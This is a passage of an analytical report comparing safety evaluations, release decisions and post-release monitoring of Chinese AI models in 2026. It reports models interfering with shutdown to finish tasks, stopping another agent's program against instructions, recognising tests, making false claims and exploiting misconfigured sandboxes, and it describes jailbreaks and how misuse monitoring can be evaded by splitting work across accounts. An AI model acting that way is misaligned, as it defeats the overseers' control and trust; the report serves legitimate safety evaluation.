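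The large drop suggests that the model interfered to complete its task, not because it had a fixed tendency to keep itself running. Fangcun's researchers thought so too. A company that uses the model and knows about this interference can therefore reduce it with a simple instruction.

However, instructions didn't always work. In one long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with that agent.

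Fangcun also warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test. A separate study, *SayDo* (2026), supports the warning. It tested how safely models control robots and checked their written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed such signs in 39 per cent of 660 episodes with hazardous tasks and 31 per cent of 660 with harmless ones. The figure for hazardous tasks stayed between 39 and 42 per cent when the researchers changed how they classified the reasoning.

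If a model behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, Fangcun's 39 per cent underestimates how often it would resist shutdown in normal use. The figure could also be too high, because a model that treats a scenario as an exercise may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Researchers can't tell which from the test results alone.

### CAICT's risk grades

CAICT's July 2025 assessment covered 15 models used for programming. Two came from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Z.ai. ChinAI (2026) gives the grades:

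| Grade | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

Most of the results are anonymous, but at least five of Alibaba's nine Qwen models must have received a medium or high grade. Eleven models received one of those grades, and DeepSeek and Z.ai together had only six models in the test. The grades concern security in programming and do not measure whether the models help with biological weapons.

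CAICT has also reported that the rate of harmful answers from an unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200 per cent, or tripled, under attack. Without the starting figure, this could mean a rise from 1 to 3 per cent or from 20 to 60. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which it called a new kind of content security risk.

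For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. The programme includes tests of security tools that use agents and an assessment of how far AI can write code without human help. The coding assessment is more relevant to frontier risk, since a model that can program for a long time without help could also do more harm on its own. But the tests are voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result has little reason to register.

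### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI runs the first Chinese platform that tracks catastrophic risks across many models. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Concordia AI launched it in 2025 with a report on 15 developers from several countries.

The platform gives each model a Capability Score and a Safety Score in each area. Capability tests measure, for example, whether a model can exploit software flaws or correct mistakes in a biological procedure. Safety tests cover refusals, resistance to jailbreaks and honesty. The Risk Index combines the two scores. It is high for capable models with weak safeguards, but strong safeguards can keep it low even for a very capable model.

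Concordia AI also identifies the models with the worst combinations of the two scores. It calls this group the Risk Pareto Frontier. A model belongs to it if no other model is both more capable and less safe. The following scores are invented:

| Model | Capability Score | Safety Score | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | Yes |
| B | 70 | 60 | No, because A is more capable and less safe |
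| C | 60 | 40 | Yes, because no model is less safe |

Most of the frontier models were reasoning models. They were far more capable than other models but had roughly the same Safety Scores, which means developers had improved their models' abilities faster than their safeguards.

The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found these trends over the previous year:

| Developer | Trend in the Risk Index |
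|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Low and stable in all four areas |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax | An early rise, then a fall in cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Tencent | A steep rise in biological risk |
| xAI | A sharp rise in loss-of-control risk |

These results are more than a year old. Concordia AI has since launched a second version of the platform, and all of these companies have released new models.

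Over the same year, the highest Risk Index reached by any model rose by 50 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biology, 31 per cent for cyberattacks and 17 per cent for chemistry. The riskiest available model, which a well-informed attacker would choose, was therefore more dangerous than a year earlier. The figures don't show that the average model became more dangerous, because they track a record, which can only rise or stay level.

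Safeguards were weakest in biology. On one set of harmful biological questions, only 15 per cent of the models refused more than four-fifths of the questions, and 35 per cent refused fewer than a fifth. In a test with 31 kinds of jailbreak, only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models consistently scored above 80 out of 100.

Overall, open-weight models were about as capable and safe as closed ones, but they scored notably lower in biology. Publishing weights therefore does not inevitably lead to the weak safeguards that CAISI and FAR.AI found in DeepSeek's models.

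### Have the models improved?

DeepSeek has the longest record, with mixed results. Concordia AI's Risk Index for DeepSeek fell during 2025 in three of its four areas. The drop probably reflects better safeguards, because newer models are rarely less capable than older ones. But in May 2026, V4-Pro still had a weakness known from V3.2. In October, Fangcun found that V4.1 was safer than V4.

These findings could all be true. Fangcun mainly tested how agents behave, while FAR.AI tested whether people could make the model answer dangerous questions. DeepSeek may have improved its agents' behavior without fixing the model's weakness to FAR.AI's attacks. Repeating those three attacks on V4.1 would take little work and would show whether this is the case.

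In CAISI's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models tested, which included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. No comparison with Z.ai's older models is available. Z.ai had published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2, so without CAISI's tests outsiders might not have known about this strength.

Moonshot's record is harder to judge because the British and American testers published no comparison of K3's safeguards with those of an earlier Kimi model. K3 is clearly better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2, and the testers found no safeguard that stopped it.

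### How they compare with Western models

Chinese models are furthest behind American ones in resisting deliberate misuse. CAISI found this gap in tests of jailbreaks and hijacking in 2025 and of biological questions in 2026. Concordia AI, which has no obvious reason to favour American companies, also found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resisted jailbreaks best.

The difference is much smaller for deception and cheating by agents. Chinese and American models made similar numbers of false claims in the tender experiment, and models from both countries exploited misconfigured sandboxes. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 approached or matched leading closed models in several areas of Fangcun's assessment. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said the problems were common to large models, not specific to DeepSeek.

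A possible explanation is that companies have to work specifically on resistance to misuse, and OpenAI and Anthropic have done more of it. Deception and cheating seem to come from a training method that all the leading developers use. Fangcun's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, said that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, can lead models to strategies their developers did not expect. No developer has shown that it can reliably prevent this.

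Not all Western models do better than Chinese ones. In Concordia AI's report, xAI's Grok had the sharpest rise in loss-of-control risk, while three Chinese developers were reducing their risks in other areas.

### The testers' interests

| Tester | How it got access to Chinese models | Interest that could affect its results |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Downloaded the weights of DeepSeek and Z.ai models | Belongs to a department that promotes American AI |
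| FAR.AI | DeepSeek's public API | Gains attention by finding weaknesses |
| Frontier Security | The public version of Kimi K3 | Gains publicity as a security start-up |
| CAICT | Invites companies to register | Works under the ministry that develops the industry |
| Concordia AI | Tests many developers' models on one platform | DeepSeek later paid it for a separate assessment |
| Fangcun AI | DeepSeek's public API | Plans to develop safety products |

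CAISI has the most obvious interest in the results. President Trump's AI Action Plan instructs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the 2025 results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Politics has also affected when results appear. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. CAISI has worked faster since then, and evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in the month it was released.

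The measurements show less sign of political influence. CAISI (2026) chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before it saw the results. It put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. But it also found V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, after finding DeepSeek's models more expensive in 2025. CAISI would have had little reason to publish that change, or GLM-5.2's good results on hijacking tests, if it wanted only to discredit Chinese AI.

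People can also use a neutral result for their own purposes. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) cites UK AISI's finding that open-weight models are catching up on cyber tasks as evidence that a "lawless" frontier is gaining on a controllable one. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with those models. UK AISI had warned only that defenders have little time to prepare.

The Chinese testers depend on the goodwill of the authorities and of the industry they assess. CAICT may keep its results anonymous so that companies will cooperate. Fangcun, however, which two Tsinghua University institutes set up in January 2026, named a famous Chinese company after finding a serious problem in its model. Fangcun took no money, free computing power or internal access from any developer and decided for itself what to publish.

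The most reliable findings are the ones that testers with opposing interests agree on. American, British and Chinese groups have all found weak safeguards in leading Chinese models. Chinese researchers also produced much of the evidence on deception.

### Access before release

No Chinese developer is known to have given any of these testers a model before its public release. Even Concordia AI's paid assessment of DeepSeek V4-Pro came months after the model's launch, and Z.ai has said it commissioned no outside testing before release.

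American developers have given CAISI more access. It tested versions of American models with their filters switched off, as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never released to the public. It could hardly have done either without the companies' help. Such access lets testers measure a model's full abilities and report problems while the developer can still fix them for all users.

Kimi K3 came closest to this among Chinese models. The British and American institutes tested it after Moonshot launched the hosted version but before it released the weights. They mention no special access from the company. Four days before the weights were released, the institutes published their finding that the model's safeguards did not prevent offensive cyber work.

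## Release decisions made on safety grounds

Three months after publishing Kimi K3's weights, Moonshot deliberately weakened its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. It announced the model on 24 October 2026. Z.ai, Tencent and Alibaba also changed releases between August and November, citing safety reasons.

Changing a release for safety reasons is stronger evidence than a statement because the company gives something up. How much credit the change deserves depends first on what the company gave up. A change to an open-weight model does little good unless the company makes it before publishing the weights. A change is also weaker evidence if the company would have made it anyway, for example to earn more money or satisfy a regulator.

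### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot found cyber-related texts and vulnerability research tasks in the model's mid-training and reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed them from both stages and kept the general coding material. Mid-training comes between the first broad training on text and the final tuning, and a model can read about attacks during it. In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks in simulated environments and earns rewards for success, which can include carrying out attacks.

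This approach suits open-weight models better than refusal training does, because a model trained less on a skill has less of that skill for a jailbreak or retraining to bring out.

Moonshot measured the effect on its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent, and a similar version without the measures scored 90.5 per cent, as The Indian Express reported. The drop looks small or large depending on what an attacker is trying to do:

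| | With the measures | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 81.0% | 90.5% |
| Problems failed | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| At least one success in two tries | 96% | 99% |
| Five successes in a row | 35% | 61% |

The score fell by 9.5 points, but the failure rate doubled. The last two rows of the table are a simple calculation that treats every attempt as independent. They suggest that the measures hardly hinder an attacker who can keep trying the same flaw, but do more against one who needs a long chain of steps to work. In practice, a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, so retrying would help less than the table implies.

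The measures slowed the growth of the model's hacking ability, but K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor on cyber tasks. One likely reason is that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, so what K3 had learned about attacks could carry over. Another is that hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Its own results on four tests, which IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces, help clarify that aim. Terminal-Bench measures general work on a computer's command line, and the other three measure cyber ability.

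| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Moonshot's internal cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 65.7 | 74.7 | 20.7 | 81.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.4 | 91.0 | 34.5 | No result |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2 | 100 | 42.4 | No result |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 | 42.3 | No result | No result | 85.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.8 | 54.4 | 15.0 | 57.1 |

K3.1 Pro nearly matches Claude Opus 5.5 on general command-line work but is well behind it on both public cyber tests, as one would expect if the filtering worked. On the internal test, the measures also lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that of DeepSeek's model to below it.

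However, K3.1 Pro scored 20 points higher on ExploitBench than GLM-5.3, which was already available to download. Moonshot can say it met its aim if the "absolute frontier" includes closed American models. But a criminal who can't get unrestricted access to those models cares more about the best model available to download, and K3.1 Pro may well have raised that level. Moonshot's standard also rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model, as do the tiers in DeepSeek's later policy.

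Moonshot made a sacrifice, but probably not a very expensive one. K3.1 Pro lost some ability that security companies might have paid for, and Moonshot had to spend computing power on a second version for comparison. The model kept the coding and office skills that most customers want.

Moonshot published the weights on 4 November (5 November in Beijing), as promised. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports two conditions in the licence. Companies that earn more than $20 million a year from offering the model as a service need an agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display the model's name. These conditions protect Moonshot's business and do not restrict what people may do with the model's cyber abilities.

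The evaluator Arena has since ranked K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on its agent leaderboard, based on more than 17,500 sessions with real users. The ranking measures how useful the model is and does not assess how dangerous it is.

Nobody outside Moonshot had verified its cyber figures when it announced the model. Outsiders will find the 90.5 per cent figure especially hard to check, because the test is internal and Moonshot promised weights only for the weakened version. They can still run public cyber tests on K3.1 Pro. The tests that the British and American institutes ran on K3 would be the most useful, because they would show how much more dangerous the new model is.

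People with the weights can also train the missing material back in. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) cites doubts in the South China Morning Post that the approach can last, given this possibility. The model's size provides some protection. Its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed, which is far too much for a home computer but not for a group that rents servers. Li Xiaojian of Fangcun, the company that tested DeepSeek V4.1, called the removal of attack material "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", but said no existing method could eliminate the risk.

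### Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August through its API and coding products, but held back the weights for about two weeks to do further safety evaluation and hardening. The company said the model's cyber skills had improved faster than expected as it scaled up the later stages of training, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*.

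| Z.ai's own results | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed within two hours | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed within six hours | 39 | 130 |

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the whole improvement came from additional training. According to Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but worse than both at exploiting them. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, notes that the model card is unusually open about this and reports the largest gains in the later stages of an attack.

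Z.ai released the weights on 28 August. Cornelißen writes that the announced date had passed by then, whereas ilSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) says Z.ai kept its promise. Z.ai had said "roughly two weeks" and took exactly two, so any delay was short.

The wait gave defenders a head start. Working with Chinese security teams, Z.ai had used its systems to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai warned affected organisations before it published the weights, which let anyone download GLM-5.3 and use it to look for the same flaws. But only 53 of the findings were public at launch, and two weeks is not long to repair so many flaws.

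The effect of the hardening is less clear. The model card released with the weights gives the same cyber scores that Z.ai had announced two weeks earlier. Either the hardening changed only which requests the model refuses, not its abilities, or Z.ai did not repeat the tests afterwards. People might be able to remove any added refusals by modifying GLM-5.3, and Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it would not be able to control such changes.

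Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 adds an unusual safeguard by requiring some companies that offer the model as a service to pass a Z.ai security review if their revenue exceeds a certain threshold. The review could stop a large cloud provider from offering the model carelessly, but it won't affect a criminal who runs it privately.

Z.ai gave up less than Moonshot did. It delayed part of the GLM-5.3 release by two weeks, during which the model was available only through Z.ai's own service. It then published the model, whose measured cyber ability had not fallen.

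### Tencent's Hy4 and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max

Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November, the day Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights. Tencent limited the model's cybersecurity training to defensive work such as finding and repairing flaws. According to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, it filtered out material on writing exploits, reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works) and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Defenders also use reverse engineering and penetration testing, so Tencent gave up capabilities that legitimate customers could have used.

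Tencent did not announce a comparison like Moonshot's, so it is unknown how much the filter weakened Hy4. Hy4 has 770 billion parameters, up from its predecessor's 295 billion, so it could be better at hacking than its predecessor despite the filter.

Tencent tested the finished model, Hy4, and its security specialists found no sign that it posed a higher risk of helping people break into software, according to Sunil and Baptista in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Tencent also concluded that Hy4 could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. Few Chinese developers have addressed such dangerous capabilities for a named model. Tencent promised to publish the weights later, together with a report on its safety tests. The findings are difficult to assess without that report, because the conclusions alone don't show how hard the testers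 tried to make the model do damage.

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November. It had filtered attack material out of the training data but kept material on detecting, verifying and repairing flaws. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max, marcado por salvaguardas* (2026) reports that the company's own experts found the model substantially better at defence and significantly safer against offensive use. Alibaba also trained the model further to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In internal tests, the company found no evidence that Qwen4-Max would significantly increase a user's ability to carry out dangerous tasks, according to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*.

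Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max, which protects against misuse better than anything the other three companies did. But outsiders can test the model only through Alibaba's service, so they can't tell whether a good result comes from the filtered training or from a filter on the company's servers.

### How these releases differ from earlier ones

Chinese developers used to publish weights with much less explanation. DeepSeek published R1's safety results eight months after releasing the model, and it reportedly documented no safety tests before publishing V3.2. Moonshot is the clearest comparison because its behavior changed within three months. It went ahead and released K3's weights after outsiders had publicly described the danger, but with K3.1 Pro it found a problem in its own training data and acted on it before anyone outside the company had seen the model.

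The safety measures in K3.1 Pro affect only the ability it adds over K3, because K3's weights are still in circulation. Competing models also limit what the measures can achieve. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's internal cyber test, and DeepSeek usually publishes its models' weights.

All four companies released their finished models to the public in some form, whereas Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Three of the four also published the weights or promised to.

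### Could something other than safety explain the restraint?

Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, link the weaker models to the draft export controls that the Chinese government announced in October. The order of events makes this plausible for some of the decisions:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Officials begin private talks with companies about restricting foreign access to advanced models |
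| 27 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights |
| 14 to 28 August | Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3's weights |
| 16 October | The government publishes the draft export controls |
| 24 October | Moonshot announces K3.1 Pro |
| 4 November | Tencent releases Hy4 |
| 16 November | Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max |

The draft itself is very unlikely to have prompted Moonshot's decision, because eight days are not enough to clean the training data, train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model and prepare a second version for comparison. Tencent and Alibaba probably also decided before 16 October, since they too had to filter the data before training.

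The private talks are a better explanation. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) describes options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Alibaba and Z.ai took part, so both had months to adapt. Moonshot and Tencent were not named as participants, but the talks became public in early July.

Tencent and Alibaba removed the attack material and kept the material on finding flaws. This also fits the draft, which would ban the export of certain technology for generating malware but only require a licence for certain tools that find flaws. However, a company worried only about safety would probably have made the same choice. Weaker cyber skills also would not exempt K3.1 Pro or Qwen4-Max from the draft's separate entry on large models, because both have more than two trillion parameters.

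Fear of American sanctions is a weaker explanation. After K3's release, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation, according to Trivium China, but removing hacking material does not answer an accusation of copying American models. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products in October. That was too late to influence K3.1 Pro's training. At most, the general hostility in Washington gave Chinese companies another reason to look responsible.

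Commercial motives explain some of the decisions well. Alibaba has a large cloud business and earns money when customers use Qwen4-Max on its servers, so it had good reason to keep the weights closed even if the model were harmless. It did announce the filtering as a safety measure. Z.ai's two-week wait is also easy to explain commercially, but the warnings it sent to software projects are harder to explain that way.

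For a young company like Moonshot, commercial interests mostly favour openness. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that open releases help Chinese start-ups attract investment and talent, and that a shortage of chips makes it hard for them to serve all their users themselves. Moonshot did publish its weights, but it weakened them first, perhaps partly to protect its reputation. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports that the company recently raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion and may list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027. A serious attack carried out with a Kimi model could ruin its plan to list.

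A model weakened to protect a company's reputation is no less weakened, but the motive affects how the company is likely to behave next. A company that fears a scandal may stop taking precautions that customers and investors never notice, and one preparing for new rules may do only what the final rules require.

Genuine concern about safety probably played some part, at least at Moonshot. The company reported that its weakened model still solved four-fifths of the problems in a hacking test, and admitted that this model was better at hacking than K3. If Moonshot had cared only about appearances, it could have announced the filtering and left out the numbers, as Tencent and Alibaba largely did. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has also said publicly that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, will become strong enough to do real harm.

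Alibaba's next releases may help show why it handled Qwen4-Max as it did. It plans to publish the weights of smaller Qwen4 models, which it can't protect with filters on its own servers. If it removes the attack material from those models too, and publishes scores with and without that material, safety will be a more convincing explanation.

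## Monitoring and incident response after release

Alibaba can monitor how customers use Qwen4-Max and act on what it finds because it has not released the model's weights. Chinese law requires providers to act on illegal content they discover. There is much less evidence that Chinese developers look for customers trying to make weapons or break into networks.

### How monitoring works

Monitoring a hosted model takes several steps, and the developer loses most of them when somebody downloads the weights.

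| Step | What the developer does on its own service | What remains when someone else runs the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Screening inputs | Checks each request, for example with a keyword list or a small classifier model | Nothing, unless the new operator adds a filter |
| Screening outputs | Checks the answer, and withholds or withdraws it if necessary | Nothing, unless the new operator adds a filter |
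| Flagging accounts | Links suspicious conversations that come from the same user | Nothing, because the developer sees no accounts |
| Human review | Has staff read the flagged conversations and judge how dangerous they are | Nothing |
| Enforcement | Warns the user, or suspends or closes the account | Legal action under the licence |
| Reporting | Informs the authorities, victims, other companies or the public | Only what outsiders tell the developer |
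| Feeding findings back | Uses the cases to improve the filters and train the next model | Better future models, but no change to existing copies |

The middle steps matter because serious misuse is rare. In an invented example, a million people each have ten conversations with a chatbot in a week, and ten of them are trying to make a biological weapon. A good filter might catch 90 per cent of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flag one harmless conversation in a thousand. It would still flag about 10,000 harmless conversations along with 90 dangerous ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

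Counting the flags on each account makes the problem much smaller:

| Accounts the company reviews | Honest users among them | Dangerous users among them |
|---|---|---|
| All with at least one flag | About 10,000 | 10 |
| All with at least two flags | About 45 | 10 |
| All with at least three flags | Probably none | 10 |

This calculation treats false alarms as random, but a virologist might set off the filter every day. A careful criminal could also spread the work over several accounts. Someone who understands biology therefore has to read the remaining conversations.

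A developer can't do any of this for a copy of its model on someone else's computer. In December 2025, Hashim wrote in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* that there were few concrete examples of serious harm from DeepSeek's models, apart from reports of some cyberattacks. This is only mildly reassuring, because DeepSeek has no record of what people do with downloaded copies.

### Prohibited content and dangerous misuse

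A company can be very good at removing forbidden content and still miss an attacker. For example, a user might ask for a script that lists the computers on a network, then one that reads login records, and later one that copies files to another server. System administrators often ask for such scripts, so nothing in any single request would justify blocking it with a content filter. An analyst would be worried to see all three requests in one account, along with the name of a hospital that the user didn't work for.

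| | Screening for prohibited content | Monitoring for cyber or biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| What the company examines | One request or answer | A pattern across conversations and accounts |
| Typical warning sign | A forbidden word or subject | A series of technical requests, many of them innocent by themselves |
| Who can judge it | A content moderator | A specialist in security or biology |
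| Usual response | Withdraw the answer | Close the account, and warn victims or the authorities |

Dong Yinpeng of Fangcun says in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that harm can now arise at any point while an agent carries out a task, not only in its final output. He argues that training alone can't keep models safe and that they also need outside monitoring while they run. Fangcun has a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is sound, because an agent can break into a database to write a report that looks fine.

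### What the companies document

**DeepSeek.** In its terms of use of 27 March 2026, DeepSeek (2026) reserves the right to use technical means, including risk filters and databases of the features of illegal content, to review users' behaviour. It says this is to meet legal and compliance requirements. Users may not generate malware, break into other people's systems, promote terrorism or produce instructions for crimes. The terms don't name biological or chemical weapons among the prohibited uses, but a ban on use for dangerous purposes that could seriously harm people's health would cover them.

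DeepSeek's penalties for breaking its rules range from a warning to closing the account and barring the user from registering again. The company also says it keeps records of suspected crimes and reports them to the authorities. These enforcement rules are adequate, but a ban on malware, for example, doesn't show that DeepSeek looks for users who make it.

The best evidence of how DeepSeek's screening works is its description of the risk-control system for R1. In that description, a second model judges only conversations that match a keyword list, so an attacker can avoid the check by choosing other words. Keyword matching suits political censorship, where the company knows many of the forbidden names and phrases beforehand, but is less useful in biology, where students and attackers use the same vocabulary.

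DeepSeek also has the data it would need to link a user's conversations. According to the privacy policy that Stanford CRFM examined, the company collects prompts, IP addresses, device identifiers and approximate locations, and uses its own identifiers to recognise a person's activity across several devices. It says it does this to make logging in easier and to protect accounts. The same records could reveal someone who returns every day with another question about a pathogen, but DeepSeek hasn't published anything about using them that way.

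The last step, feeding findings back into training, is partly documented. DeepSeek says a small portion of the question-and-answer pairs it uses in training may come from users' input, after it removes anything that identifies the users. It also writes safety data for this stage of training, but doesn't say whether attempts at misuse influence that data.

DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 is meant to cover a model's whole life, according to IT之家. But the reported details mostly concern the decision to release a model and include no schedule for checking how people use it afterwards. Mint reports that DeepSeek advises customers to limit an agent's permissions, isolate complex tasks and have a person approve significant operations. This advice is sensible and also applies to downloaded models, but it leaves monitoring to the customer.

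The Future of Life Institute noted that Alibaba's security team shares the safety work with the Qwen team. This is good for monitoring because the security team can watch for behaviour that the model's builders didn't expect. In the ROME case, the company's firewall caught the agent before the researchers did. But ROME was still in training, so the case shows only that Alibaba monitors its own network. It isn't evidence that the company monitors how customers use its models.

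Alibaba has also released guard models, separate models that classify requests and answers. Qwen3Guard, released in September 2025, labels them safe, controversial or unsafe. Its weights are public, so a business that downloads a Qwen model can run the guard beside it and restore some of the screening it would otherwise lose, but a criminal will leave the guard out. Outsiders also can't learn from the release which filters Alibaba uses on its own service, or what happens to an account after repeated unsafe requests.

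The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with incident-response infrastructure and with measures against threats from internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company. But outsiders can't look up how quickly Z.ai responds to a report or whom it informs.

Tencent has a safety framework that covers data, algorithms and operations, according to Mint. Monitoring presumably falls under operations, but Mint's one-sentence account doesn't establish whether Tencent looks for dangerous misuse or only for prohibited content.

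**ByteDance.** In August 2026 TechNode reported that ByteDance had formed a top-level department for AI data and safety. It has the same rank as Seed (which develops the company's models), Flow (which makes its AI apps) and the video platform Douyin. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok.

The rank could give the department real influence, and Wang's experience is relevant to enforcing rules against users. But TechNode's description suggests that the department is mainly a data team with a larger mandate. It finds, generates and cleans training data, sets standards for it and evaluates its quality, and it grew out of a global data team that ByteDance set up in 2023. Careful data selection can make a model safer, as Moonshot and Tencent have tried to do by removing material on cyberattacks, but it can't show what people do with the model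 after launch.

Little is known about Baidu, MiniMax and StepFun beyond the legal duties that apply to every public chatbot in China. Moonshot's practice became visible in September 2026, when outsiders found a problem with its models.

### Threat reports, bans and bug bounties

A company that monitors for dangerous misuse will eventually find some to report. OpenAI regularly publishes accounts of malicious uses it has disrupted. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign that had used Claude against about thirty organisations, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic had closed the accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. In September 2026 it said it had also disrupted attempts to use one of its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

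Such reports are evidence that a company carried out most of the steps in the chain, because it can hardly describe a campaign without first linking the accounts and reading the conversations. They also help other companies recognise the same methods. But each company chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders can rarely check them.

The best comparison available for a Chinese developer is Stanford CRFM's review of DeepSeek from December 2025:

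| What monitoring could produce | What Stanford CRFM found at DeepSeek |
|---|---|
| A description of how the company enforces its rules | Yes: warnings, restrictions, suspensions, bans and reports to the authorities |
| Figures on enforcement, such as the number of banned accounts | None |
| A procedure for reporting misuse and publishing the outcome | None, apart from a button that opens an email to the security team |
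| A procedure for reporting flaws in the model | None with deadlines or a defined process |
| A bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find flaws | None |
| A promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith | None |
| Filters or other protections for developers who build on the model | None |

Stanford CRFM gives a company credit even for admitting that it has no bug bounty or doesn't enforce its rules, so DeepSeek's missing points mean that it published neither the information nor an admission. DeepSeek's terms also conflict with the sixth item, because they forbid users to probe or test the company's software and networks for vulnerabilities without permission. This gives a researcher who finds a serious flaw a reason to keep quiet about it.

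The review is a year old and probably undercounts DeepSeek's disclosed protections. It found none against attacks on the company's own products, although DeepSeek had by then described R1's risk-control system in the appendix to its *Nature* article. The findings apply only to DeepSeek, but Z.ai and Alibaba have no known bug bounty for safety flaws either.

DeepSeek may ban users even though it publishes no figures on bans. Chinese law requires providers to report illegal use to the authorities, and DeepSeek's terms provide for such reports, so the company may share the results of its monitoring only with a regulator. Those reports can protect people in China, but they don't help a hospital in another country that faces the same attacker.

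Open weights are another partial explanation. A developer whose models mostly run on other people's machines sees less misuse and has less to report. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all run popular hosted services, where they could collect the same kinds of evidence as OpenAI.

Releasing open weights doesn't justify lacking a bug bounty, since outsiders can test a downloaded model as thoroughly as they like. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's bounties cover catastrophic risks. A bounty would be especially useful to a company that can't monitor how people use its weights, because it would give users a reason to report what they find.

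### Moonshot's review of September 2026

The most informative case of a Chinese developer's response to an outside warning concerns Moonshot. Mindgard, a security company whose researchers work from Lancaster University in Britain, tested two of its agentic models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. It got past their safeguards with a jailbreak and obtained advice on biological weapons and assassinations. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said the models then volunteered further harmful ideas that nobody had asked for. bdnews24.com's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which draws on the BBC's reporting, gives most of the dates:

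| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Mindgard finds the weakness |
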